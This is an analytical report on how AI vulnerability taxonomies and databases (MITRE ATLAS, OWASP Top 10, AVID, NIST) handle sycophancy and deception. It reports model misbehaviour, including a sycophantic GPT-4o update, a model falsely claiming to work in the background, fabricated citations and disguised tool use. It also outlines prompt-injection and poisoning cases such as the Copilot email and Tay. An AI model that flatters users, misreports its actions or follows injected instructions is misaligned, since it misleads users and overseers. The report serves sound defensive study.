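# Coverage of sycophancy and deception in AI vulnerability taxonomies and databases

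## Sycophancy, deception and how to check whether a list covers them

AI vulnerability taxonomies and databases are shared lists in which security teams and researchers record how AI systems fail or are attacked. A taxonomy is a set of defined categories, and a database holds individual records, which its editors usually sort using one or more taxonomies. The best known lists are MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10s, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database. Most are modeled on older computer security lists, which usually deal with intruders who can be stopped by a software patch.

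Sycophancy and deception don't fit that form well. Both are behaviors of a language model toward the people it is supposed to serve, and they occur mostly in conversations where there is no attacker. Whether a list covers them depends much more on the wording of its definitions than on how serious the behavior is.

### The two behaviors

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a mild case in which a visitor to a park without trash cans left their garbage hanging from a tree and asked whether that was acceptable. The top-voted human answer on Reddit said the park had no cans because visitors are supposed to take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The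 question is one of more than 11,000 queries that Cheng, Lee and colleagues used in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

Deception is model behavior that leads people to false beliefs, whether or not it serves a goal. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model GPT-5.2, gives the example of the model telling a user that it is working on a task in the background when it is not.

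Definitions of both sycophancy and deception vary. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assumes nothing about intent, because researchers can rarely observe it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, and counts sycophancy as one form of it. OpenAI's system card defines deception more narrowly, as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took.

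The same case can count as deception under one of the last two definitions but not the other. Suppose a model tells a user that a supplement works for anxiety because training has rewarded it for agreeing with people. Shi and colleagues would call that deception. Under OpenAI's definition, it counts only if the model's own reasoning contradicted the claim. So anyone who files a case as "deception" should state which definition they are using.

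### Why they are tendencies

A behavioral tendency, or propensity, is a pattern in how a model acts across many ordinary inputs, so it appears as a rate. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked the company's Claude models what to do in their personal lives. The classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are estimates because automated graders make mistakes, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the differences between topics are large.

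OpenAI put the deception rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6% in production traffic, using monitors that checked the model's written reasoning as well as its replies. This included false reports about tools, fabricated citations and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them.

A single transcript provides little evidence of how often a model deceives. If a model deceives in 1.6% of its replies, a tester who reads ten independent replies has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one deceptive reply, and needs to read nearly 190 to raise that chance to 95%. This is why developers now measure misbehavior in bulk. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million past conversations and regenerated replies with newer models to predict how often 20 kinds of undesirable behavior would occur. Even at that scale, the method cannot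 be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

The replays would also have caught "calculator hacking" before release. This is OpenAI's name for GPT-5.1 using a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. No user had asked for this, and no one had tricked the model into it.

Such tendencies come largely from training. Developers commonly have a model write replies, score them with reward signals and make high-scoring replies more likely. If the signals favor agreement, the model learns to agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in a released model. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o. The updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.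 The company's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This matches expert opinion. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that preference training of this sort is the main cause of sycophancy.

Users have some influence on how often sycophancy occurs. Anthropic found it in 18% of guidance conversations where the person pushed back against Claude, compared with 9% where they did not. But it would be a stretch to call that person an attacker, since they are the one who gets worse advice if Claude gives in.

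Users may not notice sycophancy. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them. This is a problem for anyone who collects failure reports, because the people best placed to complain are likely to be satisfied.

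### How a jailbreak differs

A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes to get past a model's refusals and obtain content its developer has forbidden. Security lists were built to record this kind of event, in which a person deliberately defeats a protection to get something. One working prompt is good evidence because another tester can try it, and the developer can then train against it or filter it.

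OpenAI's system card describes different methods for testing jailbreaks and deception. The company tests for jailbreaks by inserting known ones into requests for forbidden content and checking whether the replies are unsafe. It looks for deception by monitoring ordinary traffic and by setting up situations in which an honest model would have to admit failure. In one, it removes the images from questions about charts and checks whether the model answers anyway.

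An attacker might poison a model's training data so that it gives false answers on one subject, or hide an instruction in a web page that the model reads (a prompt injection). The user then sees the same kind of falsehood that an untampered model might have produced, but an attack catalog covers it only if an attack caused it. The text of the reply doesn't show which case it is, so someone filing a report needs evidence of where the behavior came from.

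Safety processes built around attackers can miss failures that involve no attacker. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's sycophantic update, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small group of users looked good because those users liked the model. OpenAI later said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Lists made for security teams may well have the same gap, and the only way to find out is to read them.

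### Four kinds of list

An attack catalog describes what attackers do. The main one for AI is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, modeled it on ATT&CK, its catalog of attacks on conventional computer systems. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS is intended for security analysts, AI developers and red teams, who test a system by attacking it with permission. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 contributing companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

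Ranked risk lists put a small number of dangers in order. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation best known for its Top 10 lists. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models, and a separate Top 10 covers AI agents, which act through tools. OWASP (2026) describes the current LLM edition, dated August 3, 2026, as the work of hundreds of AI security experts, written for developers, architects, security teams and heads of security. In a September release, OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

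The order in such a list reflects judgment as well as incident counts. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time running even though relatively few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A behavior may be missing from a Top 10 because the people who compiled it considered the behavior out of scope or because they ranked it below tenth.

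Vulnerability databases record specific flaws in specific products. The standard for conventional software is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly known flaw a shared reference number. AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) applies the idea to AI. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US nonprofit, runs AVID and plans a new release every one to two weeks. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* says its taxonomy is for engineering, product and policy teams. An older catalog entry, OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database*, says the taxonomy has one view for auditors, who assess a system's risks, and another for developers, who build it.

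Incident databases collect events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near-harm. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers published reports and groups those about the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that draws on news coverage. Researchers and policymakers use both to see what has gone wrong, and neither requires anyone to understand an incident's technical cause.

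### The unit decides what can go in

Every list has a unit, the kind of thing each entry describes. Many questions about how to file a finding can be answered from the unit alone, before looking at the categories. Anthropic's finding of a 25% sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships can serve as a test case for each unit in turn.

The unit in ATLAS is the technique, a way for an adversary to achieve a goal against or with an AI system. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK defines a tactic as the "why" of an attack, the adversary's reason for acting, and a technique as the "how". Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and each description begins with "The adversary is". Under the tactic Impact, for example, the adversary is trying to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data. The 25% rate does not fit this wording, because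 the people Claude was agreeing with wanted advice and were not adversaries.

In security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's intended protections. "Weakness" refers more generally to a type of flaw that can lead to vulnerabilities, such as failing to check user input, and a vulnerability is usually one exploitable instance of that flaw in one product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogs the types of weakness.

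The 25% rate hardly seems to be a vulnerability in this sense, since nobody exploits it and it breaks no protection. NVIDIA argues that "statistical behaviors", including bias and the memorization of data, are not vulnerabilities by CVE's definition and that application designers must deal with them. Its analogy is a database that an attacker can query through an insecure website. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA's examples do not include sycophancy, but a tendency that appears as a rate is clearly a statistical behavior.

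AVID uses "vulnerability" much more broadly than NVIDIA does. It defines a vulnerability as high-level evidence of an AI failure mode, and a report as one example of that vulnerability, backed by a qualitative or quantitative evaluation. Its standard example is AVID-2022-V001, which records gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased and rests on two reports that measured the bias in different settings. NVIDIA does not count bias as a vulnerability. Both refer to CVE to explain their approach, but NVIDIA applies CVE's definition, while AVID seems to have borrowed mainly the format.

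AVID's usage is far more convenient for someone who has measured a sycophancy rate. AVID's *Base Classes* sorts reports by how quantitative their evidence is, from an Issue, which rests on one or a few samples, up through more quantitative types, including Measurement. A sycophancy rate has the form of a Measurement. According to AVID, ATLAS organizes the ways someone can intentionally attack or exploit a model, while AVID is also meant to cover unintentional failures.

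An incident is an event, so it needs a time, a system and some harm or near-harm. The 25% rate has no specific time because it summarizes thousands of conversations, most of them probably harmless, rather than a single event. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a better candidate because it has dates and a known product, though a filer would still have to point to harm. A serious tendency can therefore go unrecorded in an incident database for years until someone files one bad case.

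Risk is the loosest of these terms. It means possible harm, weighed by its likelihood and severity. A measured rate helps estimate the likelihood, but a risk list doesn't record individual findings, so a reader can only match a finding to one of the published categories.

| Kind of list | Main example | What one entry describes | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack catalog | MITRE ATLAS | A technique | An account of what an attacker did or could do |
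| Ranked risk list | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A risk | No individual filings; readers match a case to a category |
| Vulnerability database | AVID | A failure mode of a model, dataset or system | A reproducible example or a measured rate |
| Incident database | AI Incident Database | An event | A dated account of harm or near-harm |

### The coverage test

Units narrow the field, but they don't finish the job. A list with a suitable unit may have no category for flattery, and a list with an unsuitable one may contain a stray entry that comes close. Four questions sort this out:

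1. Does the text of any category describe the behavior?
2. Does that category's definition admit a case with no attacker?
3. Does the category record the behavior itself, or only its effect?
4. If the list has a database, does it actually contain such records?

The answers lead to one of four results. The first is a named category, whose text describes the behavior and fits an ordinary case without alteration. For the earlier example of a model that falsely says it is working in the background, this could be a category for models that misreport their actions. If the nearest category is instead "false information reaches the user", the result is an effect-only category. The case belongs there, but the record will describe the effect on the user and omit what the model did.

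Suppose the nearest entry covers attackers who cause a model to issue false reports. Filing the case there is a forced fit, because the filer has to ignore the entry's requirement of an attacker or invent one. If the list covers only flaws in program code, the case doesn't belong on it.

A category can explicitly describe deception but treat it only as something an adversary causes. Such a category fits poorly for a model that deceives by itself, even if its title looks right. Titles are generally unreliable guides to what a category covers. A search for "sycophancy" will miss a definition that describes excessive agreement without using that word, so the search has to include plain synonyms, and someone has to read the definitions it finds.

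Categories defined only by effect capture less of sycophancy than of deception. A deceptive reply nearly always contains a false statement or a misleading omission, and a misinformation category can catch at least that. A sycophantic reply may contain nothing to fact-check, as in Cheng and colleagues' example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". A team that files such a reply under misinformation will probably try better sources or a fact-checking step, and neither would help.

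Recording effects still has some merit. People outside the company that made a model can see what it told the user, but they usually can't see its reasoning, and some kinds of deception are hard to establish without it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this at OpenAI by hiding the reasoning from the model that graded the replies. Across all the misalignment categories, their estimates of how often misbehavior occurs in real use became only somewhat less accurate. But for concealed uncertainty, where a model sounds surer than its reasoning warrants, the error roughly tripled. An outside researcher who has only transcripts may be able to prove the effect but only suspect the behavior, and then the accurate record is one that lists only the effect.

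The question about records is a check on the other three. If a named category has no entries, a filer knows that the definition permits such a case, but not whether the editors have ever accepted one. Some records describe sycophancy in their free text but are labeled only with a resulting harm, so a search by label will miss them. A fair search therefore covers the descriptions as well as the categories.

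Each result applies to one version of one list. ATLAS releases monthly updates and AVID plans one every week or two, so a result of "no place" can quickly go out of date. A filer should record the version and search date next to the result.

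## MITRE ATLAS and other lists built around an attacker

Version 2026.07 of ATLAS, whose newest entries date from July 31, 2026, has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. None of the techniques describes a model that flatters or deceives people without an attacker causing it to, even though the list has grown since 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025, and many of the additions since then concern AI agents.

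### How the parts fit together

In one case study, from August 2024, researchers from the company Zenity tested whether they could use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to divert a payment. Copilot indexes incoming email for later search. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details for a company and instructions to use only this email as a source and to cite it in a certain way. An employee who asked Copilot for that company's bank details would then get the attackers' account, with a citation that made the answer look trustworthy.

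Each technique in ATLAS serves one or more tactics, such as Initial Access or Impact. The instructions in Zenity's email are an example of LLM Prompt Injection, and the misleading reference matches a sub-technique called Citations. Mitigations are defenses, such as guardrails that filter retrieved documents before the model uses them. The case study records who acted, against what target and when. Its type is Exercise, and the only other type is Incident.

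MITRE gives every technique a maturity level, defined as the level of evidence behind its use. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated means it has been used in a red-team exercise or similar demonstration, and Realized means it has been used in a real attack. A technique's level may not reflect the incidents cited in its description. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is rated Feasible, the lowest level, although its description cites ten records from the AI Incident Database, including a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

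All three maturity levels grade evidence that an attack works. ATLAS has no field for how often a model does something unprompted. OpenAI carefully measured a 1.6% deception rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but that rate wouldn't support even the lowest level because it doesn't measure an attack.

### The adversary in the definitions

Like the tactic descriptions, the techniques refer to an adversary, and most begin with the words "Adversaries may". Someone trying to classify a case of sycophancy would probably consider External Harms (AML.T0048) first, since it deals with harm to people outside the system. MITRE defines it as adversaries abusing their access to a victim system to further their own goals. Its User Harm sub-technique covers harm to "individual victims of the attack".

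Two other sub-techniques of External Harms use looser wording. Societal Harm covers harmful outcomes that reach the public or vulnerable groups, such as children seeing vulgar content. Reputational Harm covers damage to the public's trust in an organization. Both still require an adversary, because External Harms requires one and a sub-technique is a more specific form of its parent. But neither description mentions an attacker, so a sycophancy case could appear to fit if either description were quoted alone.

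Treating the developer as the adversary doesn't work well either. A company that trains its own chatbot to flatter customers may be harming them, but it isn't abusing access to someone else's system. An outsider who took over a companion chatbot and used its warm manner to press people for money would easily fit the role. The Financial Harm sub-technique mentions "pressure to provide financial resources to the adversary".

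The ATLAS text gives little support for mapping misalignment to its techniques by treating the model as the adversary, because the model is nearly always the attacker's target or tool. For example, Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103), which MITRE added in January 2026, covers adversaries who launch agents in a victim's environment to act on their behalf. The description acknowledges that such an agent may decide for itself how to reach the adversary's goals, but presents this as the attacker's problem: "This also represents a loss of control for the adversary."

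Some entries describe conduct that a deceptive model could imitate. Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion (AML.T0097) covers malware that checks for a test environment and hides its purpose if it finds one. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be doing something similar and would mislead its evaluators about how it normally acts. But the entry is about an attacker's software, so a filer who used it for such a model would have to replace the human adversary with the model.

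MITRE has kept its focus on attackers when studying autonomous agents. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports on MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. This would have been a natural occasion to catalog agents that misbehave by themselves, but the team mapped the incidents to ATLAS and looked for the "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

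The case studies in MITRE ATLAS are also built around an attacker. Each of the first 30 (AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0029) has an entry in its "actor" field. Twenty-three are exercises, mostly by security researchers, and seven are incidents. Three of the incidents list the actor as "Unknown", but someone clearly carried out an attack. In one, an unidentified person uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organization, counts 57 case studies in all, so a filer looking for a precedent would need to check the actor field in the later ones too.

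### What a case would have to involve

LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) covers jailbreak prompts and changes to a model's weights that have the same effect. One prompting strategy in the description is to start with harmless prompts, establish trust and then gradually cross policy boundaries, which would probably work better on a sycophantic model. In that case, ATLAS would record the attacker's method, and sycophancy would at most help explain why it worked.

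The hallucination entries cover an error that can occur without an attacker. A model hallucinates when it makes something up, such as the name of a software package that doesn't exist. Under Discover LLM Hallucinations (AML.T0062), an adversary questions a model until it produces such a name. The adversary can then publish malicious software under that name, which is a separate technique, Publish Hallucinated Entities (AML.T0060). Different models have produced the same hallucinations, so another user may well receive the same recommendation and install the package. One case study, based on work by Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security, describes this attack on ChatGPT users.

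In a related entry on access to models, MITRE refers to "vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks or hallucinations". MITRE therefore seems willing to call a spontaneous model error a vulnerability if an adversary can use it. Sycophancy might get an entry if researchers showed attackers seeking out and exploiting a model's readiness to agree. For deception, much depends on the content of the falsehood. A fabricated citation with a web address could qualify if an attacker registered the address. GPT-5.2's false claim to a user that it was working in the background probably would not qualify, because it contained nothing an attacker could register.

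AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) covers adversaries who change the material a model uses to reply. Its Memory sub-technique concerns what a chatbot remembers between conversations. An adversary can plant a memory that serves a hidden agenda, and MITRE gives "manipulating the user" as an example. Flattery would qualify only if someone planted an instruction such as "always tell this user that they are right". But MITRE points out that people also change a chatbot's memory through ordinary conversation. A user who asks it to remember that they like encouragement may end up with much the same flattery without any adversary. An investigator may be able to distinguish these cases by reading the stored memories and tracing how they got there.

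ATLAS comes closest to describing deception in LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067), the parent of the Citations sub-technique from Zenity's exercise. The parent technique includes prompts that make a model "tailor its language to appear more trustworthy to the user" or manipulate the user into taking some action. The sub-technique covers wrong and invented citations. OpenAI found fabricated citations in ordinary GPT-5.2 traffic, but ATLAS covers such citations only if an adversary manipulated the output.

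Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) in ATLAS includes adversaries who "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". The April 2025 GPT-4o case is similar, because OpenAI trained that update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ATLAS would cover the case if a group of people had coordinated their ratings to make the model more flattering. As far as OpenAI's account goes, people were only rating the replies they received, so the case falls outside ATLAS even though coordinated ratings could have produced an identical model.

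Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a case that did qualify. In 2016 Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter and began to post inflammatory messages at users, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. ATLAS lists the incident as "Tay Poisoning", with "4chan Users" as the actor, because people had coordinated to feed the chatbot abusive language. The entry links to records of the same event in the AI Incident Database and AVID.

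Under the coverage test, an ordinary case of sycophancy or deception would be a forced fit for any of these entries unless there are signs of an attack, such as a hidden instruction in a retrieved document or an unexplained change to the training data.

### Deception by people who use AI

ATLAS covers deception by human attackers extensively. Phishing (AML.T0052) covers fraudulent messages that give an attacker access to a system. In one sub-technique, an adversary instructs a language model to chat with people and extract sensitive information such as passwords. Another covers cloned voices and faces, which scammers use to impersonate executives and relatives. ATLAS also has separate entries for Impersonation and Generate Deepfakes, and its mitigations include deepfake detection and user training.

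These entries can mislead someone who searches for "AI deception", since they all involve AI and a deceived person. They apply when the false message serves an attacker's aim. In a deepfake scam, for example, the model does what the scammer wants. If a company's support bot invents a refund policy, nobody asked it to, so the phishing entries don't apply even if the customer loses money.

An attacker can make a person's own assistant deceive them. In 2023, Kai Greshake of Saarland University showed that hidden text on a web page could turn Microsoft's Bing Chat into a "Social Engineer" that sought the user's personal information. The user only had to have the page open while chatting. From the user's point of view, the assistant is deceptive, but the case qualifies for ATLAS because an attacker's hidden text caused the deception.

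A search for the obvious words confirms the pattern. The table covers the tactics, techniques and mitigations in version 2026.07, plus the first 30 case studies.

| Search term | Entries that contain it | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | None | "Flattery" doesn't appear either |
| Misalignment | None | "Alignment" appears as a defense, and as something that attackers remove or get around |
| Deceptive, deceive | 3 techniques | Web pages and tool responses that mislead AI agents; a cloned voice in the title of a cited fraud report |
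| Hallucination and related forms | 5 techniques, 2 mitigations, 1 case study | Made-up names that attackers can exploit; errors that defenses should reduce |

In two of the three techniques that mention deception, adversaries deceive the AI. AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), for example, covers web pages that trick an agent into clicking a button or copying malicious code.

### Alignment as a defense

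The mitigations in ATLAS come closer to addressing sycophancy and deception. MITRE defines Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) as training that guides a model's output toward human values, goals or ethical principles. For agents, this means making decisions that support the goals of the organization and its users, and being transparent about how they make them. A sycophantic agent would often fail to support those goals, and a deceptive one would often fail to be transparent. Another mitigation, Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), includes checking replies against trusted sources to catch unsupported claims.

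A security team can cite these entries when it explains what it is doing about sycophancy. It can't file a finding under them, because a mitigation entry describes a defense and has no place for evidence of the problem in a particular model. The advice may also make sycophancy worse. MITRE's list of common ways to align a model starts with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, a form of the preference training that most of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues blame for sycophancy. MITRE does recommend that developers keep evaluating their models and retrain them on the failures they observe, which would help if someone was testing for sycophancy.

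### MITRE's reasons for the scope

Writing for MITRE, Cunningham and Dotter explain that wider use of AI makes it more important to understand how adversaries may "target, abuse, manipulate, or exploit" it. They say MITRE created ATLAS because traditional cybersecurity models, though still essential, don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. An older MITRE fact sheet lists threat assessments, internal red teaming and reports of real attacks among the practical uses of ATLAS.

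This scope is sensible, and sycophancy is missing because of it rather than through an oversight. A defender trying to anticipate an intruder's next move has little use for an entry on a chatbot that praises bad business plans.

A company that treats ATLAS as a complete list of what can go wrong with a model may overlook failures that occur without an attacker. MITRE's entry on AI red teams (AML.M0035), dated July 21, 2026, recommends that testers define the adversary's objectives, access and capabilities, and then use ATLAS to choose which attacks to simulate. These attacks might affect safety, among other things. A team that follows this advice will find out whether an outsider can make the model lie to a customer, but it may never measure how often the model does so when nobody is attacking it.

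### NIST, CVE and CWE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) explains that the 2025 edition sorts attacks first by whether the system is predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective, such as reducing a system's availability or violating privacy. This makes the taxonomy even less suitable than ATLAS for behavior that involves no attacker, because someone filing a report needs to know what the attacker wanted before choosing a category.

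NIST's "Misaligned Outputs" category (NISTAML.027) covers outputs that are misaligned because an attacker has interfered. Kiribuchi and colleagues report that it describes the same attacks as Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), but in terms of a different objective. It doesn't cover a model that gives misaligned answers because of how its developer trained it.

Kiribuchi and colleagues, of the Japan AI Safety Institute, also state the principle behind these lists. They treat AI security as the part of AI safety that protects systems from malicious actions that compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. On this view, sycophancy can be a serious safety problem without being a security problem. They name several items that they couldn't find in ATLAS in 2025, and all of them are attacks, including one that uses fine-tuning.

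Their comparison also refers to two ATLAS techniques on publishing poisoned datasets and models, AML.T0019 and AML.T0058, whose numbers are now out of date. Version 2026.07 covers both under a single technique, AML.T0115. A filed report that cites an ATLAS number without its version may soon be hard to follow.

CVE, the shared numbering system for publicly known flaws, can include flaws in what a model has learned, as two ATLAS case studies show. One covers CVE-2019-20634, a flaw in the model that Proofpoint's email filter used to score messages. Researchers built a copy of the model, worked out what it scored favorably, and used this to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. The model's scoring was statistical behavior, but someone had exploited it to defeat a protection, as CVE's definition of a vulnerability requires. No one does this in ordinary sycophancy, so NVIDIA's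 argument that statistical behaviors are not vulnerabilities applies more clearly to sycophancy than to the Proofpoint case.

The other case concerns Ray, a framework for running AI workloads on many machines. Researchers reported five vulnerabilities to its maintainer, Anyscale, which promptly fixed four. Anyscale disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, saying that Ray lacked authentication by design and that users should run it in a safe network. Attackers exploited exposed Ray systems for at least seven months, and the researchers point out that some automated scans don't show disputed CVEs. A developer could similarly answer a sycophancy report by saying that the model is supposed to be warm and supportive. The person who filed the report would then have a weaker case than the Ray researchers, who could at least point to attackers.

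CWE, the catalog of weakness types, is a slightly better fit. CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, which MITRE added in 2024, covers products that don't adequately check a model's output against their security, content or privacy policies. Suppose a health company's policy forbids false reassurance about symptoms, and its app passes a model's replies to patients without checking them. The missing check is arguably a CWE-1426 weakness even without an attacker. But the flaw is in the app, and the entry would apply equally whether the model was sycophantic or simply wrong.

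## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications: from overreliance to misinformation

OWASP's list for LLM applications also deals with software that developers build around a model. But one of its ten entries concerns what the model tells people, and it can apply even without an attack. OWASP called this entry Overreliance in the 2023–24 edition and renamed it Misinformation in the 2025 edition. Every version is about bad information that someone trusts, so the entry covers sycophancy only when the flattering answer also misinforms the user.

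### Three versions of the entry

According to the 2023–24 version of OWASP's *LLM09*, overreliance can occur when a model presents incorrect information authoritatively. Harm follows when people or other systems trust the information without checking it. The entry doesn't list causes. OWASP uses "hallucination" for any output that is factually incorrect, inappropriate or unsafe, which is much broader than the usual meaning.

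In the main example, a model gives an inaccurate answer with great authority, and the application has no checks to stop it from misleading a user. Other examples include a developer who installs a malicious package after the model suggests a nonexistent library, and a model that plagiarizes by accident.

Most of the eight remedies are ways to catch errors. OWASP recommends checking answers against trusted external sources, warning users about the model's limits and breaking complex tasks into smaller ones. It also recommends comparing several replies to the same prompt and filtering out inconsistent text. Comparing replies could easily miss sycophancy, because if the prompt includes the user's opinion, all the replies may agree with it. To detect it, a tester would have to change the opinion and keep the rest of the question the same.

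Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, dates the 2025 edition to November 18, 2024. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the risk as false or misleading information that appears credible. OWASP considers hallucination a major cause and also lists biases from training data and incomplete information.

OWASP gives four kinds of example:

- Factual inaccuracies, such as the wrong information that Air Canada's chatbot gave travelers, over which the airline lost a lawsuit.
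- Unsupported claims, such as legal cases that ChatGPT invented.
- Misrepresentation of expertise, such as health chatbots that suggested uncertainty where there was none, so that users thought unsupported treatments were still under debate.
- Unsafe code, such as a recommendation to use an insecure library.

The first remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Others include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), human fact-checking, labels on AI-generated content and user training.

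One of the two scenarios in the 2025 entry involves a company that offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate. Patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP points out that this breakdown in "safety and security" didn't require a malicious attacker. It also calls misinformation a "core vulnerability" of LLM applications. OWASP uses "vulnerability" much more loosely than NVIDIA does, so the term covers failures that ATLAS leaves out.

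The 2026 version, LLM07:2026 Misinformation, has a wider definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that appears credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Remedies include requiring the model to base its output on authoritative, current sources and to verify claims before acting on them.

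The renumbering could cause filing mistakes. According to Respan's comparison of the editions, LLM07 was Insecure Plugin Design in 2023 and System Prompt Leakage in 2025, and LLM09 is now Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. A citation of "LLM09" without a year could refer to any of three entries.

### From the user's trust to the model's output

The name Overreliance describes something the user does. By 2025, OWASP treated the model's output as the main problem and had demoted overreliance to a "related issue" that worsens the effects of misinformation. This was partly a change of emphasis, since the 2023–24 definition already started with a model that gives wrong information.

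The 2026 definition covers reliance again, but the party relying on the answer may now be another piece of software. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from an application security company, gives the example of a coding assistant that hallucinates a vulnerability and files a critical ticket about it, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. If the assistant could also change production systems, its mistake could do damage before anyone read the ticket.

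OWASP's shift in focus from overreliance to false output makes it harder for a developer to blame a gullible user for the effects of sycophancy. That is fair, since people often don't notice that a model is flattering them. But sycophancy does harm partly through users' trust. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted sycophantic models more, and an entry about false output has no obvious place for that finding. The 2023–24 version would not have covered it well either, because OWASP was worried about users trusting models that sound authoritative, whereas users can come to trust a sycophantic model because it is agreeable.

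### Which flattering answers misinform

Suppose a user asks a model for feedback on a plan to spend their savings on opening a café, and their budget leaves out the rent. A sycophantic model could reply in several ways, only some of which would count as misinformation.

| Reply | What makes it sycophantic | Does Misinformation cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cafés hardly ever fail." | The model invents a fact to support the user's hopes | Yes |
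| "Your budget covers everything you need." | The model confirms the user's mistake | Yes |
| A list of the plan's strengths that doesn't mention rent | The model withholds criticism | Arguably, as misleading (2025) or incomplete (2026) information |
| "This is so brave. Follow your heart." | The model praises the user and endorses the plan | No |

The withheld criticism is the hardest to classify. The word "incomplete" in the 2026 definition helps, since the user asked for an opinion on the plan and the reply left out its biggest flaw. But every answer leaves something out, so a filer would need to show that this omission was misleading. They would also need to show that the model hadn't just overlooked the missing rent. One way is to present the same budget as a stranger's. If the model then regularly mentions the rent, leaving it out for the owner looks like sycophancy.

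The praise may do as much harm as the invented fact, but it contains nothing a fact-checker could correct. An SC Media article produced with the OWASP project mentions poor human decision-making as a possible effect of misinformation. Praise can lead to poor decisions too, but the entry covers only those that follow from bad information. It also leaves out much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, because a model can validate someone's anger or urge them to act on impulse without getting a fact wrong.

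Sometimes a model gives the right answer and then abandons it when the user objects. The misinformation category covers the final wrong answer, but a record in that category need not mention that the model was right at first. If the model starts out wrong and the user's objection is correct, giving in produces a true answer. Counting false statements therefore understates how often a model that agrees with everyone is sycophantic.

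Among the remedies, looking up reliable sources could help with the claim that cafés hardly ever fail, but not with the praise. Fine-tuning might help or hurt, depending on which responses it rewards.

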